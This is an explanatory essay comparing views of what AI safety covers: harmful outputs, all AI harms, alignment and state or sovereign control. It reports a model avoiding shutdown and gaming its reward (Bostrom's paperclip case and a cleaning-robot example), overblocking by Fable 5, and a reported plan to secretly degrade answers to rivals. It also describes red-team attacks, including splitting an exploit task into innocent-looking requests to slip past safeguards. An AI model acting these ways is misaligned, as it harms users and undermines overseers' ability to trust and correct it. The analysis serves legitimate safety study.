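# What the Scope of AI Safety Should Include: Output Harms, Technical Alignment or Strategic Control

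## The terms in dispute and where they came from

AI safety is the field of research and policy that deals with the harm artificial intelligence systems can do. Researchers, companies and governments use the name for different kinds of work. Some mean stopping a system from producing harmful outputs, or from causing harm of any kind. Some mean getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intended. Others mean settling which country or authority can command the most important systems, withhold them or switch them off. The difference became a practical matter in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its Claude models.

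Some hospital doctors use an AI assistant run by a foreign company. Sheba Medical Center in Israel, for example, became the first hospital outside the United States to partner with OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Hospitals Follow Banks’ Playbook for Taming Generic AI* (2026). Somebody who calls such an assistant unsafe may mean that it gives dangerous advice. In May 2026 the auditor general of Ontario, Canada, found accuracy problems in all 20 of the AI scribes (programs that write up a doctor's conversation with a patient) that the province had approved. *The AI procurement question hiding in your doctor’s office* reports that twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed and nine fabricated information, though the auditor and the province disagreed about how serious this was in practice.

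Or the complaint may be about what the assistant is aiming at. Suppose the company trained it on doctors' ratings, and it learned to produce whatever earns a high rating. That is usually good advice, but sometimes it is agreement with a tired doctor's mistaken guess. Spot checks find little because each answer looks reasonable on its own, and the problem appears in a situation the company never thought to test.

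A critic who accepts the assistant's advice and its goal may still object that a foreign government can turn the assistant off. The BMA's *AI, private platforms, and the risk to NHS data sovereignty*, a blog post from the British doctors' union, points out that companies are subject to their home country's law wherever their servers are, and that in an extreme case a health service could lose access to a platform it needs. Fixing one of these faults doesn't fix the others. A hospital could switch to a domestic assistant and get worse advice, or keep a foreign one that has never given bad advice and suddenly lose access to it.

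### Harm, hazard, safety and security

Engineers who work on aircraft and nuclear plants have exact terms for this, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) sets out for an AI audience. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is one that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. In the hospital, the scribe's tendency to write down the wrong drug is a hazard, a doctor signing the note unread is a hazardous event, and the harm is any resulting injury to the patient.

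Harm has no agreed definition. Safety engineers count physical and environmental damage and, increasingly, some psychological damage. Some people who write safety arguments for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) count only catastrophes, and one group sets the threshold at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal is then a hazard only once the damage passes that threshold, and who decides.

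Definitions of safety also differ over misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts with nominees from over 30 countries, defines a system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. It uses "security" only for resilience against technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model's source code. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) instead distinguishes the two by intent, defining safety as avoiding unintended harm and AI security as resilience against deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

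Their illustration comes from computer networks. Noise on a line can corrupt a message by accident, so the sender adds a checksum, a short number that the receiver recomputes to check that it matches. A checksum doesn't protect against an eavesdropper who rewrites the message, because she can recompute the number too, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. The same distinction applies in medicine, where an assistant might misread an X-ray because of a flaw in the image, which is a safety problem, or because somebody poisoned its training data, which is a security problem and needs a largely different remedy.

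The line between safety and security is clear for X-rays but much less clear for misuse. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give answers its safeguards should block. Lin and colleagues classify jailbreaks as a security problem because the attacker acts on purpose. Yet they count content filters, which jailbreaks are meant to defeat, as safety tools, and they accept that a safety failure can cause a security failure and vice versa. Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, a jailbreak that makes harmful misuse likely is itself a safety problem. People who use different definitions can therefore disagree about whether a jailbreak makes a model unsafe, even when they agree on the facts.

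### Alignment and sovereignty

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its designers or operators intend, including in situations nobody tested. Alignment is separate from competence, so an aligned assistant can still recommend a wrong dose because it lacks the knowledge. Definitions leave open whose goals count. Bengio and colleagues allow for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. In the hospital, these could be the goals of the company, the doctor, the patient or the health ministry, which sometimes differ.

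AI sovereignty is a country's capacity to make and carry out its own decisions about AI. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, define it as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a range from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers. The word "sovereignty" also covers several political projects. In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) reviewed 72 sources and found that writers on digital sovereignty used the word for state authority, industrial autonomy, personal self-determination and collective control over infrastructure or data.

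For AI safety, it is important to distinguish between sovereignty as independence from foreign suppliers and sovereignty as authority at home. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) calls the second "domestic sovereignty", meaning how a state organizes public authority within its borders and whether that authority can enforce its decisions. A government can have strong domestic sovereignty and still rely on foreign AI. It can also make its AI companies' foreign customers less independent by tightening control over those companies.

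### Legal, operational and behavioural control

"Control" is just as ambiguous, as the order of June 2026 shows. Legal control is the lawful right to give orders about a system. On 12 June the US government told Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order, which the government did not publish, was an export control, a legal restriction on giving a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the order's most likely legal basis as a 2018 statute that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence.

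Operational control is the practical ability to run, change or stop a system. When the US government ordered limits on foreign access to Anthropic's top-tier models, it relied on others to carry out the order. Anthropic disabled the models for every customer, foreign or not, to be sure of complying. It also asked Amazon's cloud unit to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

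Behavioural control is the ability to make a system do what people tell it to do without also doing something harmful. Anthropic had less of this kind of control over Fable 5. It could stop the model completely within hours, but it could not guarantee what the model would do while running. The company understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak of the model. It disputed that this jailbreak mattered, but also wrote that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

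Legal control can also come with very little operational control. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, distinguishes jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership from the ability to observe a system, decide and act. Tran gives the example of a public service that wants to leave its cloud provider. The service may have to rewrite its applications, move large datasets, replace its identity and monitoring services, rebuild the models it has adapted and retrain its staff. The state keeps full jurisdiction throughout but may have no workable way to change supplier without disrupting the service.

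Much writing on AI safety conflates these senses. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, define control in their glossary as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes halting it. By that definition, a hospital that can shut down its AI assistant has control of it, even if the hospital doesn't know how to make the assistant give sound advice.

### How the names changed

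Concern about controlling advanced AI is older than the term "AI safety". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". He added that such a machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces this concern from Good to the institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. The institute first set out to build a "Friendly AI" and only later turned to the dangers of building one.

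The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the best-known example, a superintelligent system with the single goal of making paperclips. Such a system has reason to turn the Earth into a paperclip factory and to stop anyone who would interfere, since interference means fewer paperclips. Bostrom argued more generally that gathering resources and avoiding shutdown would help a capable system achieve almost any goal. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide audience. At this stage, researchers used philosophy and decision theory to study future machines.

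Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, moved it to machines that engineers could experiment on. Several of them worked at Google Brain, and Dario Amodei went on to co-found Anthropic. Their subject was accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design of real AI systems, and they remarked that public discussion often called the prevention of accidents "AI safety". A fictional office-cleaning robot illustrates their five problems:

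- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: rewarded for seeing no mess, it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it has to treat a stray phone differently from a stray sweet wrapper, though it can seldom ask anyone whether they lost something.
- Safe exploration: it may try out mopping strategies, but must never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
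- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office become dangerous on a factory floor.

The first two problems come from giving the system the wrong objective. Oversight is hard when the right objective takes too many resources to check often, and the remaining problems arise during learning, even when the objective is correct. *Concrete Problems* supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but set it aside as a different class of problem. It also moved away from discussing superintelligence because extreme scenarios can lead to imprecise speculation. It thus made "safety" broader than Bostrom's concern but much narrower than the list of harms people now discuss under that name. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the original paper's definitions to real cases to look for aspects that such frameworks do not adequately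 address.

David Krueger, an AI researcher and a founding research director at the British government's AI safety institute, recalls in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that people worried about human extinction took up the term "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an effort to make the worry respectable by linking it to more ordinary problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. "Alignment" was then the more radical term and referred to the problem of keeping a superintelligent system from acting against its makers. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, he wrote that "alignment" had become the more popular term for technical work on extinction risk. A researcher recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

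On his account, language models arrived in between. OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next word of internet text. It could translate a list of fruit into French if a user laid out the first few pairs, but it did not follow instructions. Alignment techniques turned that ability into a product anyone could use, and many researchers came to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger objects that this usage makes things look better than they are, because a company that calls its model aligned may mean only that the model seems aligned to its own staff.

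This is one participant's memory, and the part about motives is his interpretation. The text of *Concrete Problems* only partly supports his account. Amodei and colleagues did turn to everyday machine learning, but they also expected the same problems to become more important as systems grew more capable, which is a reason to study them early that has nothing to do with public relations.

The scope of "safety" meanwhile kept widening. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which added questions about monitoring and about the wider setting in which a system operates, including cyber threats that AI makes worse. The first International AI Safety Report, in 2025, covered malicious use, bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. The second, in February 2026, narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left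 several of those subjects to others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) nonetheless groups loss of control, downstream impacts and secure testing facilities under risk assessment. Some governments, including Britain's, have replaced "safety" with "security" in the names of their institutes.

### Why the boundary matters

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the boundaries of a research field have practical effects. They shape what its members read, whom they work with and which projects they take seriously. They also influence whom people outside the field regard as experts and whom policymakers listen to. These effects grow as journals, departments and funding bodies form around the field. The argument rests on the general sociology of academic disciplines, so it gives a reason to expect these effects in AI but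 does not measure their size.

This choice has practical consequences for funders and legislators. Lin and colleagues expect rules against accidents to emphasise testing before release, and rules against attackers to require cybersecurity standards and incident response plans. The same term can also have a different meaning in law. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that come from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, such as upheaval in the labour market. A company could therefore meet a legal duty to manage systemic risk as the Act defines it without addressing the risks Bengio and colleagues describe.

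There are now five positions on what AI safety should cover. The last two are forms of strategic control, the view that safety depends on the power to command, withhold, inspect or switch off important AI systems.

- The output harm view: AI safety means keeping models from saying or producing things that do harm, such as working attack code or abusive text.
- The broad harm view: AI safety covers all work aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI.
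- The alignment view: AI safety means making systems that pursue the goals people intended, also in situations nobody tested.
- The independence view: a country is unsafe while a foreign government or company can cut off the AI it relies on.
- The state authority view: the state, and not a private company, must have the last word on how people use powerful AI.

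## Safety as preventing harmful outputs

The output harm view is closest to what AI companies already do before they release a model. A company writes down what the model must not produce, trains it to refuse, adds filters, pays people to attack it and publishes how often it failed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, covers each stage. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. The public gets Fable, and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can get Mythos, which blocks less. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company kept that arrangement when it upgraded both in November.

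### From a written policy to a failure rate

The policy has to be specific enough that someone can grade an answer against it. Anthropic tests its models in 16 policy areas, including illegal substances, disordered eating and targeted violence. Some of the distinctions are narrow. Fable 5.1 will look for security flaws in source code, but Anthropic blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that software companies ship. Defenders usually have their own programs' source code, while attackers often have only the binary.

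Refusal training teaches the model to follow the policy. The developer rewards the model for declining a forbidden request, or for answering only the harmless part of it, and penalises it for refusing ordinary requests. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company can also make the refusals of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September, stricter for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

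A trained model still answers some requests it should refuse, so developers add classifiers, separate programs that screen what users send and what the model produces. Anthropic's cyber classifiers work in two stages. A probe reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation, and screens all traffic for anything related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines the conversations the probe flagged, and the two results determine whether the request is blocked. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead.

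The next step is to attack the model, which the industry calls red teaming. Anthropic uses a language model without safeguards as an automated attacker. It gets 400 calls to make Claude do something a program can check, such as encrypting a victim's files and contacting the attacker's server. If Claude blocks a request, the attacker can rewind the conversation and try another approach. Outside firms attack the model too. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) from Fable 5.1 alone. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two.

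The developer then reports the results as rates. Anthropic's main figure is the harmless response rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answered without helping with the harm. Anthropic measures it using single requests in seven languages.

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
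| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Other companies build on the model through the API, and a system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's first message. Neither column includes the classifiers that Anthropic runs in production. Fable 5.1 failed on about one harmful request in 19 over the bare API and about one in 210 on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Long conversations are harder. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases on the API and 94% on claude.ai, with wide margins of error.

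A model that refused everything would get a perfect harmless response rate, so Anthropic also counts refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Fable 5.1 refused none of these requests on the API and 0.34% on claude.ai.

### The case for judging outputs

The main argument for this view is that outputs are observable. People can read what a model wrote or check what an agent did to their files, but nobody can yet confidently infer a model's goals from its parameters. Ontario's auditor general could find accuracy problems in 20 AI medical scribes without a theory of their goals.

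Testers can also check outputs before release, while the developer can still change the model. SecureBio, which assesses biological risk, got early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. Its staff found that one early variant, which ran without the outer layer of biological classifiers, rarely refused requests from a benchmark on evading screening. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request on the task, and released the model on 17 November. Users were probably never exposed to this fault, since every variant with full production safeguards had refused all along. Still, within about three weeks, the testers found that a layer of protection was missing and OpenAI restored it.

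Rates can also be used to compare models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These comparisons work best within one company. OpenAI and Anthropic use different prompts, and Anthropic says it grades its harmful-request tests conservatively, so OpenAI's 91.5% and Anthropic's 99.53% don't show which company has the safer model.

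Finally, it is easier to hold a company responsible for a harmful output. If a company promises that its model won't write ransomware and the model does, a regulator or a court knows whom to question. Responsibility is much harder to assign when no particular output causes the harm, as with the loss of a profession.

### What ten thousand clean tests prove

Suppose a developer sends a model 10,000 forbidden requests and gets no harmful answer. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the model fails on a fraction *p* of such requests, and the trials are independent, the chance of a completely clean run is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

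(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0003.

With 95% confidence, the test rules out failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. The same calculation gives a limit of roughly 3/*n* for any large number *n* of clean trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 30,000 failures over 100 million uses of the kind tested. The true number could be far smaller, since this is only the highest rate reasonably consistent with the test results. To lower that limit to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million trials without a failure. The estimate also depends on how many requests are of the kind tested. If only one in a thousand of the 100 million requests is a forbidden one, the upper limit would be about 30 failures.

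The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that users choose requests as the testers did. Even ordinary test sets fit the first assumption poorly. If the 10,000 prompts are 200 ideas, each worded fifty ways, a model that has learned to refuse an idea will tend to refuse all fifty versions. The evidence is then closer to 200 trials, and the bound rises to about 1.5%.

Attackers violate both conditions. A phrase might defeat the safeguards every time but appear in only one ordinary request in a million. A random test of 10,000 ordinary requests would have about a 99% chance of missing it. Someone who discovers the phrase can use it in every request and post it online for others. The safeguards would then fail on nearly all of these people's requests, even though the developer's test found no failures.

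Persistence helps an attacker even without such a discovery. At a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, an attacker who makes 400 independent attempts has about an 11% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers do better because they learn something from each refusal about what to change, which is why Anthropic lets its automated attacker see when Claude has blocked it.

Red teaming is the better evidence, though it measures the effort needed to break safeguards and doesn't yield a failure rate for the public. Trajectory Labs' 74 hours of red teaming show that a break is not easy to find, but a criminal group or an intelligence service can spend much longer looking. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the alleged jailbreak behind the June order "in over 99% of cases", but that figure applies to only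 one known technique. In September, Anthropic judged that breaking its cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible", and its tests don't justify a stronger claim.

### Capability behind the safeguards

A refusal rate measures what gets past a model's safeguards, but not what the model could do without them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested this capability using a cyber range, a simulated company network for practising attacks. The range, called Zero Energy, had stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which the institute published in December 2026, reports that both models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed.

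GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the last one, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

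The institute ran the models with their cyber safeguards off. It warns that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged", as they are in the public version. Thesis9 adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore doesn't show that the public version would break into a real company, but it does show how much now depends on the safeguards.

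Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the refusal rate in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests rose from 59% to 91.5%, while success on Zero Energy rose from no runs to every completed run. The evidence supports calling the newer model safer if we look only at outputs, and more dangerous if we look only at capability.

Another example is Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, two versions of one model with identical parameters. With safeguards off, Mythos wrote full working exploits in 245 of 250 trials against a version of Firefox's JavaScript engine that lacked the browser's sandbox and some other defences. Fable performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because its classifiers keep sending those requests to Opus 4.8. If safety is only about outputs, Fable is much safer than Mythos. But a thief who copied Fable's parameters would have Mythos, since the classifiers run separately from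 the model.

A defender of the output view can answer that a capability harms nobody until it produces something. That is true, and it means the safeguards have to work wherever the model runs. Besides refusal tests, the view therefore has to include protection against theft, such as the encryption OpenAI uses for saved copies of its models, and account for open-weight models, whose users can leave out the developer's classifiers.

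### The same words for different users

Even perfect safeguards would depend on identifying which outputs are harmful. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in March 2024 that a model often lacks the information to do this. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, starts with the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that lures the recipient to a harmful link or attachment. The message itself may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a file. The file makes the message malicious, but the model never sees it. A model that refused to write any such message would also have to refuse ordinary business email.

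Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem in other kinds of misuse. Someone who wants to mislead people can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Someone who wants to make a pathogen will mostly ask about ordinary biology. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its outputs. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They allow exceptions for content that is wrong whoever asks for it, such as sexual images of children, and they don't claim that training models to refuse is useless.

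Trajectory Labs' work on Fable 5.1 supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. When the testers stated their objective, the safeguards blocked them. In ten sessions they instead split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational, such as requests for fixes with tests to verify them, and Fable 5.1 answered without being given the target or the overall aim. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic replies that this took a lot of manual work and that it expects weaker models to produce comparable results unaided. If so, the marginal risk, which is the measure Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, is small. But each of Fable 5.1's answers was within policy, so a better refusal rate would not have prevented the exploits.

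Grading presents the same difficulty. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model declined to name a drug dose for injection and then explained how to inject more safely, as a nurse at a needle exchange might. The grader marked many answers of this kind as failures because they included practical detail, though many of them discouraged drug use.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay is now out of date in one respect. It said that the information a bioterrorist would get from a model was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the hard part. Anthropic now judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. Given that risk, a developer may reasonably block many harmless biology requests to stop a few dangerous ones.

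Cullen (2024) replies more generally in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the setting where people use it, and that a blanket rule in either direction doesn't help. Developers have since moved roughly that way. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky, and Anthropic checks who is asking before it grants access to Mythos. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated part of this, since they thought it far easier to judge an account from hundreds of queries than to judge each query alone.

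These measures supply some of the missing context, so the output view is still workable if outputs are judged together with the user and the setting. Anthropic's table suggests the same approach, since Fable 5.1 has the worst score of the four models on the bare API and nearly the best on claude.ai, and whether it is safe therefore depends on the setting. The modified view also makes responsibility less clear. Narayanan and Kapoor think people hold on to the idea of a safe model partly because it would make liability clear, but once email providers and other third parties have to supply part of the defence, the developer is no longer solely responsible.

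Missing context also leads to overblocking, as they predicted. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. The rate was much higher for scientists. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI saw refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions, and that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks in another test, Agents' Last Exam. The low rates of needless refusal in the September system card don't reflect this, because Anthropic measured them without the production classifiers. Anthropic does say that Fable 5.1's classifiers raise fewer false alarms.

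### Whether limits on speech are safety

Other critics accept that filters work but object to calling them "safety". They argue that a company that stops a model from expressing certain opinions is censoring it, and that the word "safety" makes the censorship sound like engineering. By mid-2024 this complaint had become a political cause in the United States. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* describes how a correction meant to stop an image generator from showing only white professionals could produce an all-Black portrait of the country's founders if set too high. Critics on the right took such results as proof of political bias. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds competing models, said that AI "should not be taught to lie" and led an effort to make "AI safety" mean removing such limits.

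The complaint is strongest where a rule rests on a contested judgement about what is offensive or true, and weak against a rule on ransomware. A hospital that loses its records is harmed just the same whatever anyone thinks about free speech, and the code is useful to the attacker because of what it does to a computer, whether or not it persuades anyone. Both kinds of rule can appear in the same usage policy and count towards the same overall failure rate, which is a good reason to publish results by category, as Anthropic does for some subjects. A company may still decide that it doesn't want its product to write racist jokes, and it can defend that as an editorial standard without claiming that the jokes and the ransomware are the same kind of danger.

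Commercial interests, like political ones, can be presented as safety. When Anthropic announced Fable 5, it planned to subtly degrade the model's answers to people who seemed to be developing competing frontier language models, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called this "shockingly hostile". One could defend the plan as safety if rivals were likely to release dangerous models without safeguards, but it would protect Anthropic's market position either way. The secrecy is a separate problem, because neither a user nor an outside tester trying to count the safeguard's interventions can tell a deliberately degraded answer from an ordinary mistake. For requests about cybersecurity or biology, by contrast, Anthropic tells users when Opus 4.8 has taken over, as Interconnects' *Claude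 Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* notes.

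## Safety as preventing every kind of harm from AI

AI can cause harm even when its output is correct. If a hospital's AI scribe writes perfect notes and the hospital then dismisses its medical secretaries, counting the scribe's errors won't reveal the harm. On the broad harm view, AI safety covers the secretaries' job losses, as well as biased loan decisions, surveillance, ransomware and human extinction.

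The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this view the Safety Conception. By their definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". Because the definition depends on a project's aim, it includes failed attempts to reduce harm and excludes discoveries that reduce harm only by accident. The word "development" extends the definition to harm done before anyone uses a system, such as pollution from generating the electricity for training or bad working conditions for the people who prepare the data. The definition sets no minimum severity for the harm.

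### The concept people profess and the one they apply

Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect many AI safety researchers to agree with this definition but complain that the same researchers often don't act on it. They distinguish a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they are applying, from its operative concept, which determines what they include.

They find two narrower concepts in use. On the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems. Wikipedia's entry on AI safety, for example, first lists accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then says the field is particularly concerned with existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. On the Engineering Conception, work counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering. The evidence is quotations from papers,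 websites and mission statements, which show that people use these concepts but not how many do.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025, applying the narrow definition of safety found in AI companies' frameworks. Of the 2,182 papers that fit this definition, 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, which assigned most work on social bias to ethics. An abstract may also leave out the harm that a technique would prevent.

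They also found that several papers reported that toxicity filters and alignment training, which are safety measures, harm racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English, yet presented the harm as an ethics problem. This finding is harder to explain away because, under the Safety Conception, repairing a safety filter that harms its users is plainly safety research.

### Which concept would be best to have

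A gap between what people profess and what they apply doesn't show which concept they should keep. To settle that, Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering, a method that asks which concept it would be best for people to have, whatever they currently mean by the word. Astronomers did something similar in 2006 when they redefined "planet" in a way that excluded Pluto. The method needs a statement of what the concept is for, and the argument then has five steps:

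1. A concept of AI safety should explain why the field's typical projects belong together (purpose A), and it should help to reduce the harm AI causes (purpose B).
2. Harm reduction explains what very different projects have in common, such as philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power and technical work on detecting unusual inputs.
3. A narrower definition excludes typical projects, and a wider one adds projects that have no common aim.
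4. A research community that chooses projects and experts by how much harm they can be expected to prevent will prevent more than one that first rules some out by topic or method.
5. The Safety Conception therefore serves both purposes best, and researchers and policymakers should apply it as well as profess it.

The third step is persuasive for language models. A model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text, and researchers study both problems with the same techniques. Researchers also do most technical safety work on existing models, and little of it applies only to catastrophes.

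The fourth step is weaker. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imagined communities, one for each conception, and stipulate that the first chooses its projects purely on merit, which almost guarantees that it comes out best. Real funders have to guess at merit, and a definition only determines which projects are eligible. A broad field might favour work on whatever harm is easiest to measure, and a narrow group of specialists might prevent more harm than a large mixed one.

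They do give two practical reasons to expect the broad field to do better. Under the Catastrophic Conception, researchers who experiment on today's models must also claim that their results will carry over to future systems. Mostly researchers who already accept the catastrophic framing will make that claim, so the field will shut out others whose results are equally good. A company could also talk about distant disasters while resisting effective regulation now, which critics call safety-washing.

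Some readers will worry that work on catastrophes would lose funding. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented the most harm. They suspect that it doesn't prevent the most harm. Someone who thinks extinction is likely will expect that it does, and may not trust a field that covers every kind of harm to reach that conclusion.

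### Where harm from AI begins and ends

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition is broad. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and frameworks, and research aimed at reducing the harm from any of them would count as AI safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, offers a similarly broad definition and mentions the hard case of whether air pollution is a matter of car safety. People usually use "car safety" to mean protection from crashes, and leave exhaust fumes to environmental policy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition makes no such division for AI, so a data centre's emissions count as a safety issue.

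Defining AI safety as preventing harm excludes research on how AI could help people flourish, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on transparency as something valuable in itself, because none of this work aims to reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also say that questions of power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, yet they list private concentration of power among the topics that clearly belong to AI safety. One way to reconcile these claims is to separate the effects of power from the right to hold it. A study of how a dominant AI company might raise prices or distort elections is about harm. Whether anyone gave that company the right to make decisions for others is a separate question, which remains even if the company decides well.

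Loss of access is a harder case. Suppose a foreign government cuts off a hospital's AI assistant and patients suffer. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) describes safety as protecting a system's surroundings from the system, and security as protecting the system from outside threats, including threats to its availability. Khlaaf would treat the cut-off itself as a security matter because an outside actor has made the system unavailable.

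Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wording is looser, since it covers harm from a system's "deployment". If the hospital dismissed its secretaries and discarded its old software when it adopted the assistant, patients may now be worse off than if the hospital had never adopted it. Deploying the assistant created the dependence, so the harm comes partly from AI. But suppose the assistant was catching cancers that doctors used to miss, and without it the hospital misses them again. Patients are then worse off than they were last week, but no worse off than at a hospital that never had the assistant. By the second comparison AI has harmed nobody, and the definition doesn't specify which comparison to use.

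This definition therefore covers part of what people want from AI sovereignty. Research on backup systems, or on making it easier to change supplier, would count as safety research because it reduces the harm done if a supplier cuts off access. A country might also want to make its own decisions about AI even if its foreign supplier were perfectly reliable, but that wish falls outside the definition. Within a country, the definition covers which arrangement between the state and its AI companies leads to less harm, but not who has the right to decide.

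### One name for extinction and fair lending

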